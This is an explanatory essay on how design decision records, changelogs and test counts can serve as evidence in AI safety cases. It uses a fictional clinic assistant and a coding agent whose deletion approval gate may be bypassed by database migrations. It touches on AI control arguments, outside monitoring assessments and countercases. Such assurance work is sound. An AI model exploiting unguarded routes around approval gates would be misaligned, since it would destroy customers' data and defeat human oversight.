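# Engineering decision records as evidence for AI safety assurance

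## The records engineers keep and what safety assurance asks of them

Software engineers record a lot about their work, including why they chose one design over another, what changed between versions, and how many automated tests passed. Safety assurance, the work of giving people good grounds to believe that a system is acceptably safe, also relies largely on documents. Engineers' existing records are therefore an obvious place to look for evidence that an AI system is safe. But engineers write these records for one another, which raises the question of what someone who has never met the team and may never see the code can infer from them about safety.

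All the examples below come from the development team of a fictional product, an AI assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages for a small group of clinics.

### Decision records

A decision record is a short dated document that states a design decision, its context, the alternatives considered and the expected consequences. The clinic team's fourteenth might read:

> ADR 14: Dose check on outgoing replies
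>
> Status: Accepted, 3 March 2026
>
> Context: In trials the assistant sometimes gave a dose for the wrong age group. Pharmacists work weekdays only. Blocking every mention of medicine would stop most useful replies.
>
> Decision: We will pass every reply that mentions a dose through a second model, and hold the reply for a pharmacist if that model finds a mismatch with the patient's file.
>
> Consequences: Fewer wrong doses should reach patients. Replies will take about two seconds longer. Held replies will wait over the weekend.

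The programmer Michael Nygard proposed this layout in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), under the name "architecture decision record", usually shortened to ADR. The title is a short noun phrase with a number that the team never reuses. The status is "proposed" until the people with a stake in the project agree, then "accepted". The context describes the technical, political or social pressures on the decision in neutral language. The decision is written in full sentences beginning "We will". Under consequences, the team lists all the effects it expects, including unwelcome ones. The record is a page or two long and is kept in the same repository as the code. Nygard coined the term and argued for keeping the document lightweight, but the practice of logging decisions is older, as the article *Architecture Decision Record* on Martin Fowler's software site points out.

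Nygard's five parts have no heading for the date or the alternatives, so a reviewer looking for the options the team rejected may have to search the context section, and may not find them there. *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) compares five templates, which differ on this point. The Y-statement compresses a decision into one sentence, while arc42 spreads it over many sections of a full architecture document. Tyree and Akerman's template, the oldest of the five, calls for detailed rationale and implications. MADR, a one-page format from 2018, compares the pros and cons of each option. The British government's *Architectural Decision Record Framework* (2025) keeps Nygard's parts and adds the date, the people consulted and links to supporting documents.

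When a team reverses a decision, Nygard's rule is to keep the old record, mark it "superseded" and point to its replacement. He reasons that newcomers who can't find the motive behind a puzzling design must either accept it blindly or change it blindly, and that it helps to know what the decision used to be even after it has lapsed. If nobody rewrites old records, they also show outside readers what the team believed at the time, including its mistakes, though Nygard was not writing about this benefit. Under the British framework, teams should regularly review and update their records as the context or consequences change, so those records may contain hindsight. If reviewers can access the repository's version history, it will usually show them who changed what and when.

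Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023), in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, searched GitHub and found 921 public repositories with at least one such record. About half held between one and five, which suggests that these projects may have only tried the practice, although the number of repositories with records was rising every year. Where projects used the records more systematically, two or more people wrote them over a longer period. Most repositories followed Nygard's template.

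The figure of 921 depends on how the team searched. Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, explain that the team searched for Markdown text files with the word "decision", in folders with names like "adr" or "design", then removed false hits by hand. This search would have missed records in a wiki or in a company's private code. This matters here because GitHub's *Why Write ADRs* describes the practice as more popular in long-lived corporate codebases than in open source, and the large AI developers keep most of their code private. Buchgeher's numbers therefore don't show how many decision records an AI company has.

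Two later findings affect how far the existing records can be trusted. Su and colleagues looked for 1,235 of the files in Buchgeher's dataset and found only 980 in their original locations; teams had renamed, moved or deleted the rest. Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, counted 5,800 records in the same 921 repositories and found that teams had opened about 63% of them with the status "accepted" or an equivalent. The researchers interpret this as skipping the deliberation that the format is supposed to capture. It could also mean that teams debated the decision in a meeting and filed the record afterwards. Either way, a record first filed as "accepted" is poor evidence that anyone weighed the decision before making it.

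Decision records also mainly cover large choices, such as which database to use. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for storing design reasoning alongside each code change, points out that the far more numerous small choices, such as how one function handles an error, mostly go unrecorded. Small choices can still cause harm. Suppose the clinic assistant's second model doesn't answer within its two seconds. An engineer decided whether the reply then goes out unchecked or waits, perhaps in a single line of code, but ADR 14 doesn't record that decision.

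### Changelogs and test counts

A changelog, in the sense used here, is any running record of what changed between versions. The word covers release notes, the commit messages that programmers attach to each saved change, and the descriptions on pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. The clinic team's entry for one version might be:

> 2.3.0 (12 May 2026)
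>
> Added: Replies in Spanish.
>
> Changed: The dose check now skips replies under 40 words, which halves the average delay.
>
> Fixed: Appointment times no longer appear in the wrong time zone.

Many software projects use "changelog" more narrowly, following the Keep a Changelog convention, which defines it as a curated list of the notable changes in each version. The convention sorts changes into six types: added, changed, deprecated, removed, fixed and security. Commit messages do not count as a changelog under this convention, because a commit records a step in the source code, while a changelog entry records a difference that users would notice and may summarize several commits. Release notes are narrower still, covering only the main changes in one release, often in a marketing voice.

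Someone therefore decides which changes are notable, with users in mind. Keep a Changelog advises that internal changes rarely deserve an entry. This suits readers who want to know whether an upgrade will break anything, but it is awkward for a reviewer, because a change that users can't see can still weaken a safeguard. The convention also allows a team to correct old entries and suggests, but does not require, noting the date of the correction. A changelog may therefore have been edited after the fact, which Nygard's rule of superseding is meant to prevent in decision records.

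The test count is the shortest of the three. It is a statement of how many tests a team ran and how many passed:

> Build 2.3.0: 412 tests run, 412 passed.

A test here is usually a small program that gives part of the system a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the test's author expected. The line above contains neither the inputs nor the expected answers. All 412 tests could pass even if none of them included a short reply with a wrong dose.

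### Safety cases, audits and regulators' reviews

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add the word "defensible", which is useful because a safety case is meant to be challenged. The practice grew up in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, assurance there meant following set rules for product design until a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that such rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their own systems comprehensively. A safety case makes the developer responsible for that examination, starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe.

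A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, or about how it was made, that the safety case is meant to justify. For the clinic assistant, one claim might be that no reply with a wrong dose reaches a patient before a pharmacist has read it. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones that would together make it true: the dose check examines every reply that mentions a dose, the check recognises nearly all mismatches, and a pharmacist reads each held reply before it goes out. Evidence must support each smaller claim, and the argument must explain why that evidence is relevant and sufficient. Buhl and colleagues insist on this explanation. They require a safety case to conclude that the risk is acceptable, so a folder of relevant documents does not qualify, and neither does a checklist of good practices that the developer followed.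 Many engineers' records are process evidence, about how people made the system, but the top-level claim concerns the system itself and needs product evidence as well.

Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. AI developers are at an early stage with them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", on the grounds that AI systems are harder to argue about rigorously than aircraft or reactors.

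An audit compares what an organisation did, or what a system does, with criteria set beforehand, such as a standard, a contract or the company's own policy. The auditor, who should be independent of the team, reports whether practice met the criteria, so a company can pass an audit against weak criteria. Audits and safety cases often overlap, because an auditor may review a safety case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the OpenAI guidelines, describes two such checks: a colleague who was not involved in the original drafting writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and auditors get enough access to verify what the safety case contains. Independent reviewers can also examine more than documents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce,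 would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

A regulator must decide whether a product meets the law's requirements. It may read a safety case and an auditor's report, or do the review itself. It can then license the product, refuse it, attach conditions or demand more information, and its decision has legal force.

ADR 14 would serve a different purpose in each setting. In a safety case, it might support a small claim about what the team intended. An auditor checking compliance with a company rule that teams must document significant design decisions might care mainly that the record exists, whatever the merits of the decision. A regulator might care most that the record shows the company knew on 3 March 2026 that its assistant sometimes gave children adult doses.

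### The system as intended, as built and as operated

Even when records are honest, a reviewer can mistake which system they describe. ADR 14 records the design intent, meaning what the designers wanted the system to do: every reply that mentions a dose goes through the check. The system as built is the software and models the team produced. From version 2.3.0 onward, it lets any reply under 40 words through unchecked, including "Take two tablets every four hours". The system as operated is whatever runs in the clinics on a given day, with its settings, its users and the staff around it. Suppose one clinic never installed the update, and a manager at another, tired of replies piling up over the weekend, switched off the hold from Friday evening to Monday morning. ADR 14 still has the status "accepted", although patients of this small group are now dealing with three different systems.

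Decision records describe the system as intended at the time of writing, and even their section on consequences is a forecast. Changelogs describe the system as built, but only as a series of changes, in the words of whoever made or summarised them. An entry that reads "fixed" means that its author believed the fault was gone. Test counts also concern the system as built, but they cover only one build, under conditions the testers chose. They partly reflect intent too, since each expected answer is somebody's opinion of what the software should do.

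None of the three describes the system in operation, so a reviewer also needs operating logs, the settings in force at each site, and incident reports. The guidelines that 卜 reports provide for one such source by requiring that all records of what AI agents did during training, evaluation and internal use be stored in a form that nobody can alter.

Reading the code does not close the gap either. Su and colleagues asked language models to judge whether projects' source code complied with their decision records. The researchers had to allow a third answer besides yes and no, because code cannot show whether a team followed some decisions, such as those about organisation, process or cost. The models were also less accurate on decisions that depended on how a team had deployed the software. ADR 14 is partly a decision of this kind, because its protection depends on a pharmacist being at work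 to read the held replies, which the code cannot show.

A safety case has to cover the system as operated, because its argument is valid only under stated conditions. Buhl and colleagues include in those conditions who can use the system, what safeguards surround it and how long the assumptions hold. If the clinics' safety case assumes that the hold is always on, the manager's weekend setting takes the assistant outside those conditions, and no engineer will have recorded the change.

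### Notes for a colleague

Nygard asked engineers to write each decision record as if in conversation with "a future developer". GitHub says the records are for "future you". GDS's *Documenting architecture decisions*, guidance for British government software teams, explains that they preserve reasoning for the current team after the people behind it have left. The readers now also include AI coding agents. In a focus group convened by van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) and described in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, practitioners said that they commonly have AI tools write decision records, which then serve as memory for these agents.

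All of these readers work on the system. A developer who doubts a record can open the code, run the tests or ask around, and if the record is wrong, the usual result is some wasted time. The author can leave out whatever the team already knows. An outside reviewer often can do none of these things, lacks the team's shared knowledge, and may be deciding whether patients should be exposed to the product. The author's incentives also change once a licence or contract depends on how the reviewer reads the record.

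Some organisations that publish decision records already warn against relying on them too heavily. The Western Australian government offers its agencies a library of decision records as reusable patterns for designing secure digital services, with a table that maps them to security and compliance requirements (WA Government, 2026). An agency can adopt a pattern and still build something different, and the library's introduction cautions that the records "do not by themselves prove project or agency compliance".

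## Deciding which safety claims a record can support

The Western Australian library warns that decision records don't prove compliance. What they do support depends on the claim being made, so the reviewer's first step is to write down that claim. A reviewer who reads the records first may come away with only a general feeling that the team was careful, which is little help in deciding whether to approve a product. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, argue that the sufficiency of evidence about software can be judged only against a specific, explicit claim.

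### A claim about deleting data

The main example from here on is an invented AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes and runs code in its customers' systems. Its maker tells customers that the agent never deletes data without human approval. A reviewer is examining release 4.2 and has four records:

In ADR 22, accepted on 9 February 2026, the team decided to send every delete command through an approval gate, which holds the command until a person approves it. Pull request 318, merged on 2 March 2026, added the gate for file and database deletes. The changelog for release 4.2, dated 8 June 2026, lists a new ability for the agent to run database migrations. All 1,140 tests run for that release passed.

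A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, sometimes by removing a whole table.

The maker's claim is too loose to check. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a claim should specify the property the system will have, the assumptions about its surroundings, and how dependable it will be, preferably as a number. That number can differ between properties. In the report's example, a railway signal could be allowed to wrongly show "stop" once in 10,000 hours, which only delays trains, but to wrongly show "go" no more than once in 100 million hours. The coding agent's errors also differ in severity, since asking for approval unnecessarily wastes a few seconds, while failing to ask when it should may lead to a customer losing a database.

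A tighter version might read:

> In release 4.2, with the approval gate on, no command from the agent removes or overwrites a customer's stored data until a person has seen and approved the command. At most one such command in a million gets past the gate without approval.

Writing this down has already exposed a gap in ADR 22, which covers "every delete command" but not an agent destroying a file by saving an empty one over it.

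### If the claim were false

Next, the reviewer asks what the record would look like if the claim were false. Suppose the gate doesn't cover migrations, so the agent can remove a table without asking anyone. ADR 22 would still have the status "accepted", because engineers adding a feature in June rarely reopen a decision from February. Pull request 318 would read the same. All 1,140 tests would pass unless one of them tried a destructive migration. These three records look the same whether the claim is true or false, so they can't help the reviewer decide.

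Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, make this comparison the basis for weighing evidence in a safety case. They require evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, the counterclaim. If *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim, the reviewer estimates P(e | c), the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c), the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The idea goes back to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who took the logarithm of the ratio between the two. A popular later measure, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

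> weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The weight is positive when a record supports the claim, near zero when the record is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative when the record counts against the claim. For the claim that the gate covers every route to deletion in release 4.2, the reviewer might put the chance of finding ADR 22 at 0.95 whether the claim is true or false, which gives a weight of zero. For the claim that the team meant deletions to wait for approval, the estimates might be 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, which gives the same record a weight of 0.8.

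Asking how likely the evidence is under a given claim is more useful than asking how probable the claim is given the evidence. A reviewer who already trusts the company can answer "very" to the second question without learning anything from the records. The first question is also usually easier to answer for a concrete observation, according to Bloomfield and Rushby.

One of their examples concerns a test oracle, which decides whether a test's outcome was correct. The team offers evidence that it validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed slightly since then. The old validation does not show how the oracle handles the changed requirements, so without further evidence it carries no weight. Records inherited from an earlier release of an AI system can be challenged in the same way.

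The numbers are mostly an aid to thinking, and Bloomfield and Rushby generally recommend rough grades such as low, medium and high instead. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and found that Bloomfield and Rushby don't specify how much weight is enough. They presume that the threshold depends on the use, such as how much harm the system could do. A reviewer has to choose a threshold, preferably before reading the evidence.

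### Process evidence and product evidence

ADR 22 and a colleague's approval of pull request 318 are process evidence, because they concern how the team worked. The code of release 4.2, the results of running it and the logs from customers' systems are product evidence. A test count fits neither category neatly, because it is the team's statement about product evidence that the reviewer has not seen.

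Certification of many manufactured goods focuses on the product. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford begin with the example of a baby walker, which has to go through precisely defined tests with measurable outcomes. Software certification has tended to examine the developers' process instead, and they argue that this has to change if software is to be reliable.

The National Research Council explains why inspecting the process works better in a factory than in software. A production line makes thousands of identical items, so a sample shows how good the process is, and the process predicts the quality of the items nobody sampled. Software teams rarely make the same thing twice. A better process can lead to better software, but the committee found the correlation too weak to serve as evidence of dependability, and warned that even an organisation with the best process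 can produce seriously flawed software. Some certification schemes imply that following their strictest process brings the failure rate below one per billion hours, and the committee wrote that such claims "have no scientific basis". Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, also see a "large inductive gap" here, and propose narrowing it with an explicit argument about the product.

In the coding agent example, two senior engineers could review pull request 318, the team could follow every step of its written procedure, and an auditor could confirm all of this, yet the gate could still miss migrations. The slides *5 Criteria for Credibility* describe process arguments as arguments by "delegation", acceptable from consumers but not from producers. This is presumably because a producer can examine the product, while a consumer may have no better evidence than the producer's good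 habits.

Good process may make software safer. In the summary of their 2007 report, the National Academies attribute much of the excellent record of avionics software to a safety culture that the industry's standards may have encouraged. That is a reason for a regulator to require good process across an industry, but a reviewer can't use it to determine whether a particular gate holds.

Product evidence also needs some process evidence to be usable. A test result applies to the build the team tested, and only build and release records connect that build to the one customers are running. According to the 2007 report, every case for dependable software will rely on process in this way. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, likewise considers it sensible to combine compliance with standards and a safety argument specific to the system. Process evidence is most useful when it answers a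 narrow question, such as whether the file customers download is identical to the one the team tested. A general claim that the team follows a rigorous release process adds little to a safety case.

### Four claims about the approval gate

A reviewer can match the claim about the coding agent with records more easily by splitting it into four smaller claims: that the team designed an approval gate for every deletion, that it built the gate, that the gate still covers every route to deletion in release 4.2, and that the gate holds each command until a person has approved it.

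| Smaller claim | Record that bears on it | How strongly | Corroboration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate was part of the design | ADR 22 | Strongly, if the team wrote it before the code | Version history showing who wrote the text and when |
| The team built the gate | Pull request 318 | Moderately: its author describes the change, perhaps inaccurately | The code change itself, and proof that it is in release 4.2 |
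| The gate covers every route to deletion in release 4.2 | All changelogs since March | Weakly in favour; strongly against, if an entry adds a route that bypasses the gate | A list of every command and permission that can remove or overwrite data, drawn up from the release itself |
| The gate works | Test count for release 4.2 | Weakly, without the tests behind it | The tests' inputs and expected results, attempts by an outsider to delete data without approval, and operating logs |

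The record gives weaker support to the claims lower in the table, which matter more to customers. For example, knowing what the team intended in February does not reassure a customer whose data table has disappeared.

Changelogs are more useful for challenging the claim than for supporting it. If no entry mentions a new way to delete data, there may be no such way, or nobody may have thought the change notable. The entry about migrations, by contrast, gives the reviewer something definite to investigate. The National Research Council treats any modified system as a new one, because a local change can alter the behaviour of parts that nobody touched, and it wants developers to re-examine their evidence after every modification.

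Together, the four claims must also imply the original one. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step of a safety argument to be deductive, so that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. Where they don't, the author should add the missing condition and support it with evidence. Here the missing condition concerns people, because the tighter claim requires that a person has seen the command, and the gate can't ensure that by itself. It might display a request and wait for a click, as specified, while a tired engineer approves 200 requests a day without reading them. The 2007 report counts people as components of the system and calls for an estimate of how likely they are to behave as the safety argument assumes.

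The same report describes a 1993 accident at Warsaw airport in which software met its specification but failed at its purpose. The software kept an Airbus's reverse thrust disabled until both sets of landing gear were compressed, which its designers took to mean that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, overran the runway and hit an embankment. A reviewer who only compared the code with the specification would have found nothing wrong.

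Splitting a claim also shows how quickly modest doubts accumulate. If the reviewer is 90% confident in each of the four claims, and the claims are independent, confidence that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. They probably aren't independent, because a team that forgot migrations when designing the gate may well forget them when writing the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby also give a more cautious rule, which is to add up the doubts, so four doubts of 10% leave confidence of at least 60%. This arithmetic shows where more evidence would help, but it shouldn't settle an approval. Graydon and Holloway, whose work they cite, examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that every one could produce implausible results.

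### Evidence from development and evidence at release

The table includes both records made months before the release and checks on the finished product. Safety researchers disagree about how much of an AI safety case each kind of evidence should make up.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument that a developer might make: that the AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that other measures would stop it from causing one (control), that it would not cause one even though it could (trustworthiness), or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe (deference). This framework and that of Buhl and colleagues both concentrate on the decision to deploy.

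Feakins and colleagues consider a case of this sort inadequate. In their view, no other safety-critical industry would let a developer call a product safe because tests of the finished version found nothing wrong, without considering the decisions that shaped it. Aerospace engineers do test what a bird strike does to a propeller, they say, but aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made all through development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They add that AI researchers justify borrowing the safety case by pointing to its use in these older industries. That justification weakens if the researchers leave out the part that covers the system's whole life. The criticism fits some of its targets better than others. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl's team briefly discusses steps throughout a system's life, and that Clymer's team thought its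 framework could be adapted to decisions about training.

Aviation history supports them on one important point. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, in which engineers check that the system as built satisfies its safety requirements. It traces all the failures to the earlier step of deciding whether those requirements deal with every hazard. In the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight control software, the requirements had not dealt properly with a fault in a single sensor. Even a thorough release test can repeat this kind of omission. If the coding agent's designers never thought of a migration as a deletion, they would write no test for it, and the count would still be 1,140 out of 1,140.

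Early decisions also determine how hard the evidence will be to produce. The National Research Council holds that strong evidence generally can't be generated once a system is finished, and advises making each critical property depend on one small component, or at most a few. The agent's designers could have added an approval check to each command that deletes data, but a reviewer would then have to find and examine every such command. They could instead have removed the agent's permission to delete anything and given that permission only to the gate, so that the reviewer could concentrate on the gate and the agent's permissions. A reviewer can learn where to look from a decision record that explains this choice, but still needs to check the permissions in release 4.2.

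The comparison with aircraft is weaker for the language model itself. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training it, whereas aircraft engineers build to a detailed specification. A model's behaviour can change with its instructions or with further training. If another company supplies the model, that company may also update it in ways the product's maker can't control. No decision record from February could anticipate all of this. Tests at release don't fill the whole gap either. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that very high confidence also requires thoroughly understanding how critical components work inside, which nobody yet does for large language models.

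How much the development records can contribute therefore depends on the kind of safety argument. The approval gate belongs to a control argument, and it is ordinary software that engineers can specify, read and trace from one version to the next. Feakins and colleagues are right that tests at release are not enough for the gate. If the maker had instead relied on training the model to ask before deleting anything, that would be a trustworthiness argument, and a decision record would show only what the team had tried to teach. Careful decisions would still be worth having, but they would be a poor guide to what the model learned, so the evidence would have to come mainly from the behaviour of the model in release 4.2.

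### Safety cases as paperwork

People assembling evidence for a safety case usually want the case to succeed. The best-known warning is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, an aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the official review of the loss, described the safety case in a speech to the nuclear industry. The work was outsourced in 2004 and 2005, and it produced a great deal of paperwork to show that the aircraft was safe but missed obvious risks. He called the result "paper safety" and listed its faults, including prior assumptions of safety, audits that looked only at process, and "archaeological documentary exercises". The last phrase would also describe a software team's search through two years of pull requests for ones that support a claim its sales staff have already made.

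According to the Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, safety cases for offshore installations now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that writing safety cases for AI has bad "epistemic effects", meaning that it harms the way developers reason about risk. In Feakins and colleagues' summary of the objection, Greenblatt wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

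They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that paper safety results from doing this badly. This is reasonable, but the Nimrod's safety case also looked like a proper one, and a reviewer needs some way to tell the two apart. The Nimrod Review suggested changing the name to "risk case" so that authors would focus on what could go wrong. Clymer's team briefly recommends that reviewers read risk cases alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that the review proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it.

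*Assurance 2.0*, by Bloomfield and Rushby, offers a more practical reply. It accepts that confirmation bias is a natural concern when people build a case for their own system. Outside reviewers help, but they tend to arrive only periodically and mostly late. People building a case should therefore search for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail, and record each one with the response to it. A defeater may undercut the evidence, such as the discovery that a test report covers an older version, or contradict the claim, such as a log of an unapproved deletion. A developer can also commission a separate team to write a countercase, which argues for the opposite conclusion. The dissenting report in OpenAI's guidelines is a similar device. There is little evidence yet that these methods reduce bias in practice. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers and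 managers, and left the evaluation of countercases for later.

In a countercase for the coding agent, the second team would argue that release 4.2 can delete data without approval. Its job would be easier than the first team's because it needs to find only one unguarded route, rather than account for all of them. It would probably start with the changelog entry about migrations, which the first team had little reason to cite.

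## Checking a decision record against the product and its stated reasons

The team writing the countercase may have little use for ADR 22, but the maker's own safety case relies on it to show what the designers intended. A reviewer has to decide how far to believe it. The full text might read:

> ADR 22: Approval gate for deletions
>
> Status: Accepted, 9 February 2026
>
> Context: In trials the agent deleted a folder that a customer still needed. We considered taking away the agent's permission to delete and giving it to the gate alone, but this would slow down every command.
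>
> Decision: We will send every delete command through an approval gate, which holds the command until a person approves it.
>
> Consequences: Customers will be interrupted more often. Overnight jobs will stop at the first deletion.

The reviewer should check, in order, whether this record is still in force, whether release 4.2 matches it, who wrote it and when, and whether its stated reasons are the ones the team acted on. This order saves work because the reviewer won't compare the release with a decision the team has dropped. The reasons come last because they are the hardest to check and matter only for some claims.

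### Whether the record is in force

A check can start with the record's status line, though teams use it loosely. Su and colleagues, who had language models compare decision records with source code, found 20 different labels in the status field, including "implemented", "submitted" and "WIP" (work in progress). A decision still marked "proposed" may describe something the team built long ago. One marked "accepted" may have been replaced, because people can forget to follow Nygard's rule of marking replaced records "superseded".

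The reviewer should read every later record on the same subject, because a later decision can change an earlier one without anyone editing the older file. For ADR 22, this means any later record about deletion, permissions, migrations or the gate. For example, if ADR 31 lets customers turn the gate off for overnight jobs, it changes the decision in ADR 22.

Finding no superseding record is reassuring only if the team was still writing records. Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected more than 4,500 decision records from 750 open-source repositories, an average of about six each, and fewer than 2% of the repositories had more than 25. If the coding agent's maker filed its last record in March, the absence of a superseding one in June is very weak evidence that the decision still stands. Gupta and colleagues also found blank templates, empty stubs and gaps in the numbering.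 Teams that follow Nygard never reuse a number, so a jump from ADR 26 to ADR 28 is worth asking about, though the missing record may only have been an abandoned draft.

Companies often maintain several versions of a product at once, so ADR 22 could be in force for the version under development but not for a release that the team built from an older copy of the code. The reviewer should read the records as they stood at the commit from which the team built release 4.2.

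### Comparing the record with the product

Anyone with release 4.2 can test ADR 22 by giving the agent a task that ends in a deletion and checking whether the command waits for approval. Ordinary file deletes will probably wait, so a reviewer should focus on cases such as migrations, which are the most likely exceptions to the record's "every".

This is slow work for a company with hundreds of records, and Su and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of it. They selected large, active projects from Buchgeher's 921 repositories, with more than about 28,700 lines of code and 1,184 commits. They found 980 usable records in 109 of these projects. Some records contained more than one decision, so they had a model split them, which produced 1,471 decisions. Of these, 1,317 had a status that they treated as accepted.

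For each decision, a search program retrieved the five snippets of source code closest to it in meaning. Marco-o1, a small reasoning model, took the decision and the snippets as input and assigned one of three labels: compliant, not compliant, or impossible to decide from the code. Three more small models, Mistral-Nemo, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, then did the same with Marco-o1's answer added to their input. The four models' labels agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the researchers checked the labels for a sample of 305 decisions and judged Marco-o1 right in 91% of cases, Qwen3 in 90%, Mistral-Nemo in 85% and Llama 3.1 in 83%.

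| Label | Models, all 1,317 decisions | People, sample of 305 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 58.2% | 58.7% (179) |
| Not compliant | 17.1% | 21.3% (65) |
| Not decidable from code | 24.7% | 20.0% (61) |

Su and colleagues do not print the people's totals, but these are the numbers that fit their published accuracy and recall figures.

The researchers told the models to answer "not compliant" both when the code contradicted the decision and when none of the snippets showed any trace of it, so the 17.1% isn't simply the share of decisions that projects violate. Five snippets are a tiny part of a project with 28,700 lines or more, and a team could have followed its decision in a file that the search never retrieved. The researchers also counted decisions marked "proposed", "submitted" or "WIP" as accepted, although a project that hasn't carried out a proposal has violated nothing. Both choices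 raise the figure. The models also sometimes mistook partial compliance for full compliance, which lowers it, so the true rate of violations could be above or below 17.1%. The human reviewers' figure of 21.3% has the same problem, since they worked from the same snippets and definitions. They also saw the models' answers while judging, which may have drawn them towards agreement.

For a safety reviewer, the more worrying mistakes are wrong answers of "compliant". The published figures imply that Marco-o1 gave this answer for 199 of the 305 decisions and that the human evaluators disagreed with 20 of them. They thought five of the 20 decisions were not compliant and that the code could not settle the other 15, for which the model should have answered that it couldn't tell. Roughly one in ten of its "compliant" answers therefore had no adequate basis.

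The researchers also sorted the 92 decisions in the sample that models had misjudged. The largest group, with 39 cases, was infrastructure and deployment decisions, such as how a team packages its software, which cloud services it uses and how it configures them. The models lacked specialised knowledge of the tools, and the search may have missed some evidence because it covered source code files and teams often put such settings elsewhere. Another 24 cases involved broad principles with no definite test of compliance, and 16 concerned how parts of a system interact. The most common cause of error, in 41 cases, was misreading the logic of the decision, for example where it set several conditions and the code met only some.

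Checking ADR 22 could easily produce this kind of error. A search for code resembling "send every delete command through an approval gate" would probably return the gate but could miss the migration code, which may contain neither "delete" nor "approval". A model shown five snippets of a well-built gate would then reasonably answer "compliant". To check a decision containing the word "every", someone has to look for code that doesn't resemble the decision.

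The four models are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, which can search a whole repository and run the software, so a reviewer's tools are probably more accurate now than these figures suggest. Stronger models still can't check decisions whose outcome lies outside the code.

### How many records to check

Suppose the maker's teams have 400 decision records in force for release 4.2, and the maker claims that fewer than 5% are wrong, meaning that the release does something other than what the record describes. Checking all 400 would take weeks, so the reviewer can instead check a random sample and work out what they could conclude about the full set if no record in the sample were wrong.

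If a share *p* of the records is wrong, the chance that one randomly drawn record is right is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The reviewer wants a sample large enough that a clean result would be unlikely, with a chance of 5% or less, if as many as 5% of the records were wrong:

> 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05
>
> n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

So the reviewer needs 59 records. If 5% or more of the maker's records were wrong, a random sample of 59 would contain no wrong records less than one time in 20, which is what "95% confidence" means here. The probability that the claim is true also depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of records, so it slightly overestimates how many the reviewer needs. If the maker has exactly 400 records, 55 would be enough.

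Now suppose that three of the 59 turn out to be wrong. The observed rate is 3/59, or 5.1%, but the true rate could be a good deal higher if the reviewer was lucky in the draw. The exact upper bound is the value of *p* at which a sample of 59 would contain three or fewer mismatches only 5% of the time. Adding up the chances of none, one, two and three gives:

> (1 − p)⁵⁹ + 59p(1 − p)⁵⁸ + 1,711p²(1 − p)⁵⁷ + 32,509p³(1 − p)⁵⁶ = 0.05

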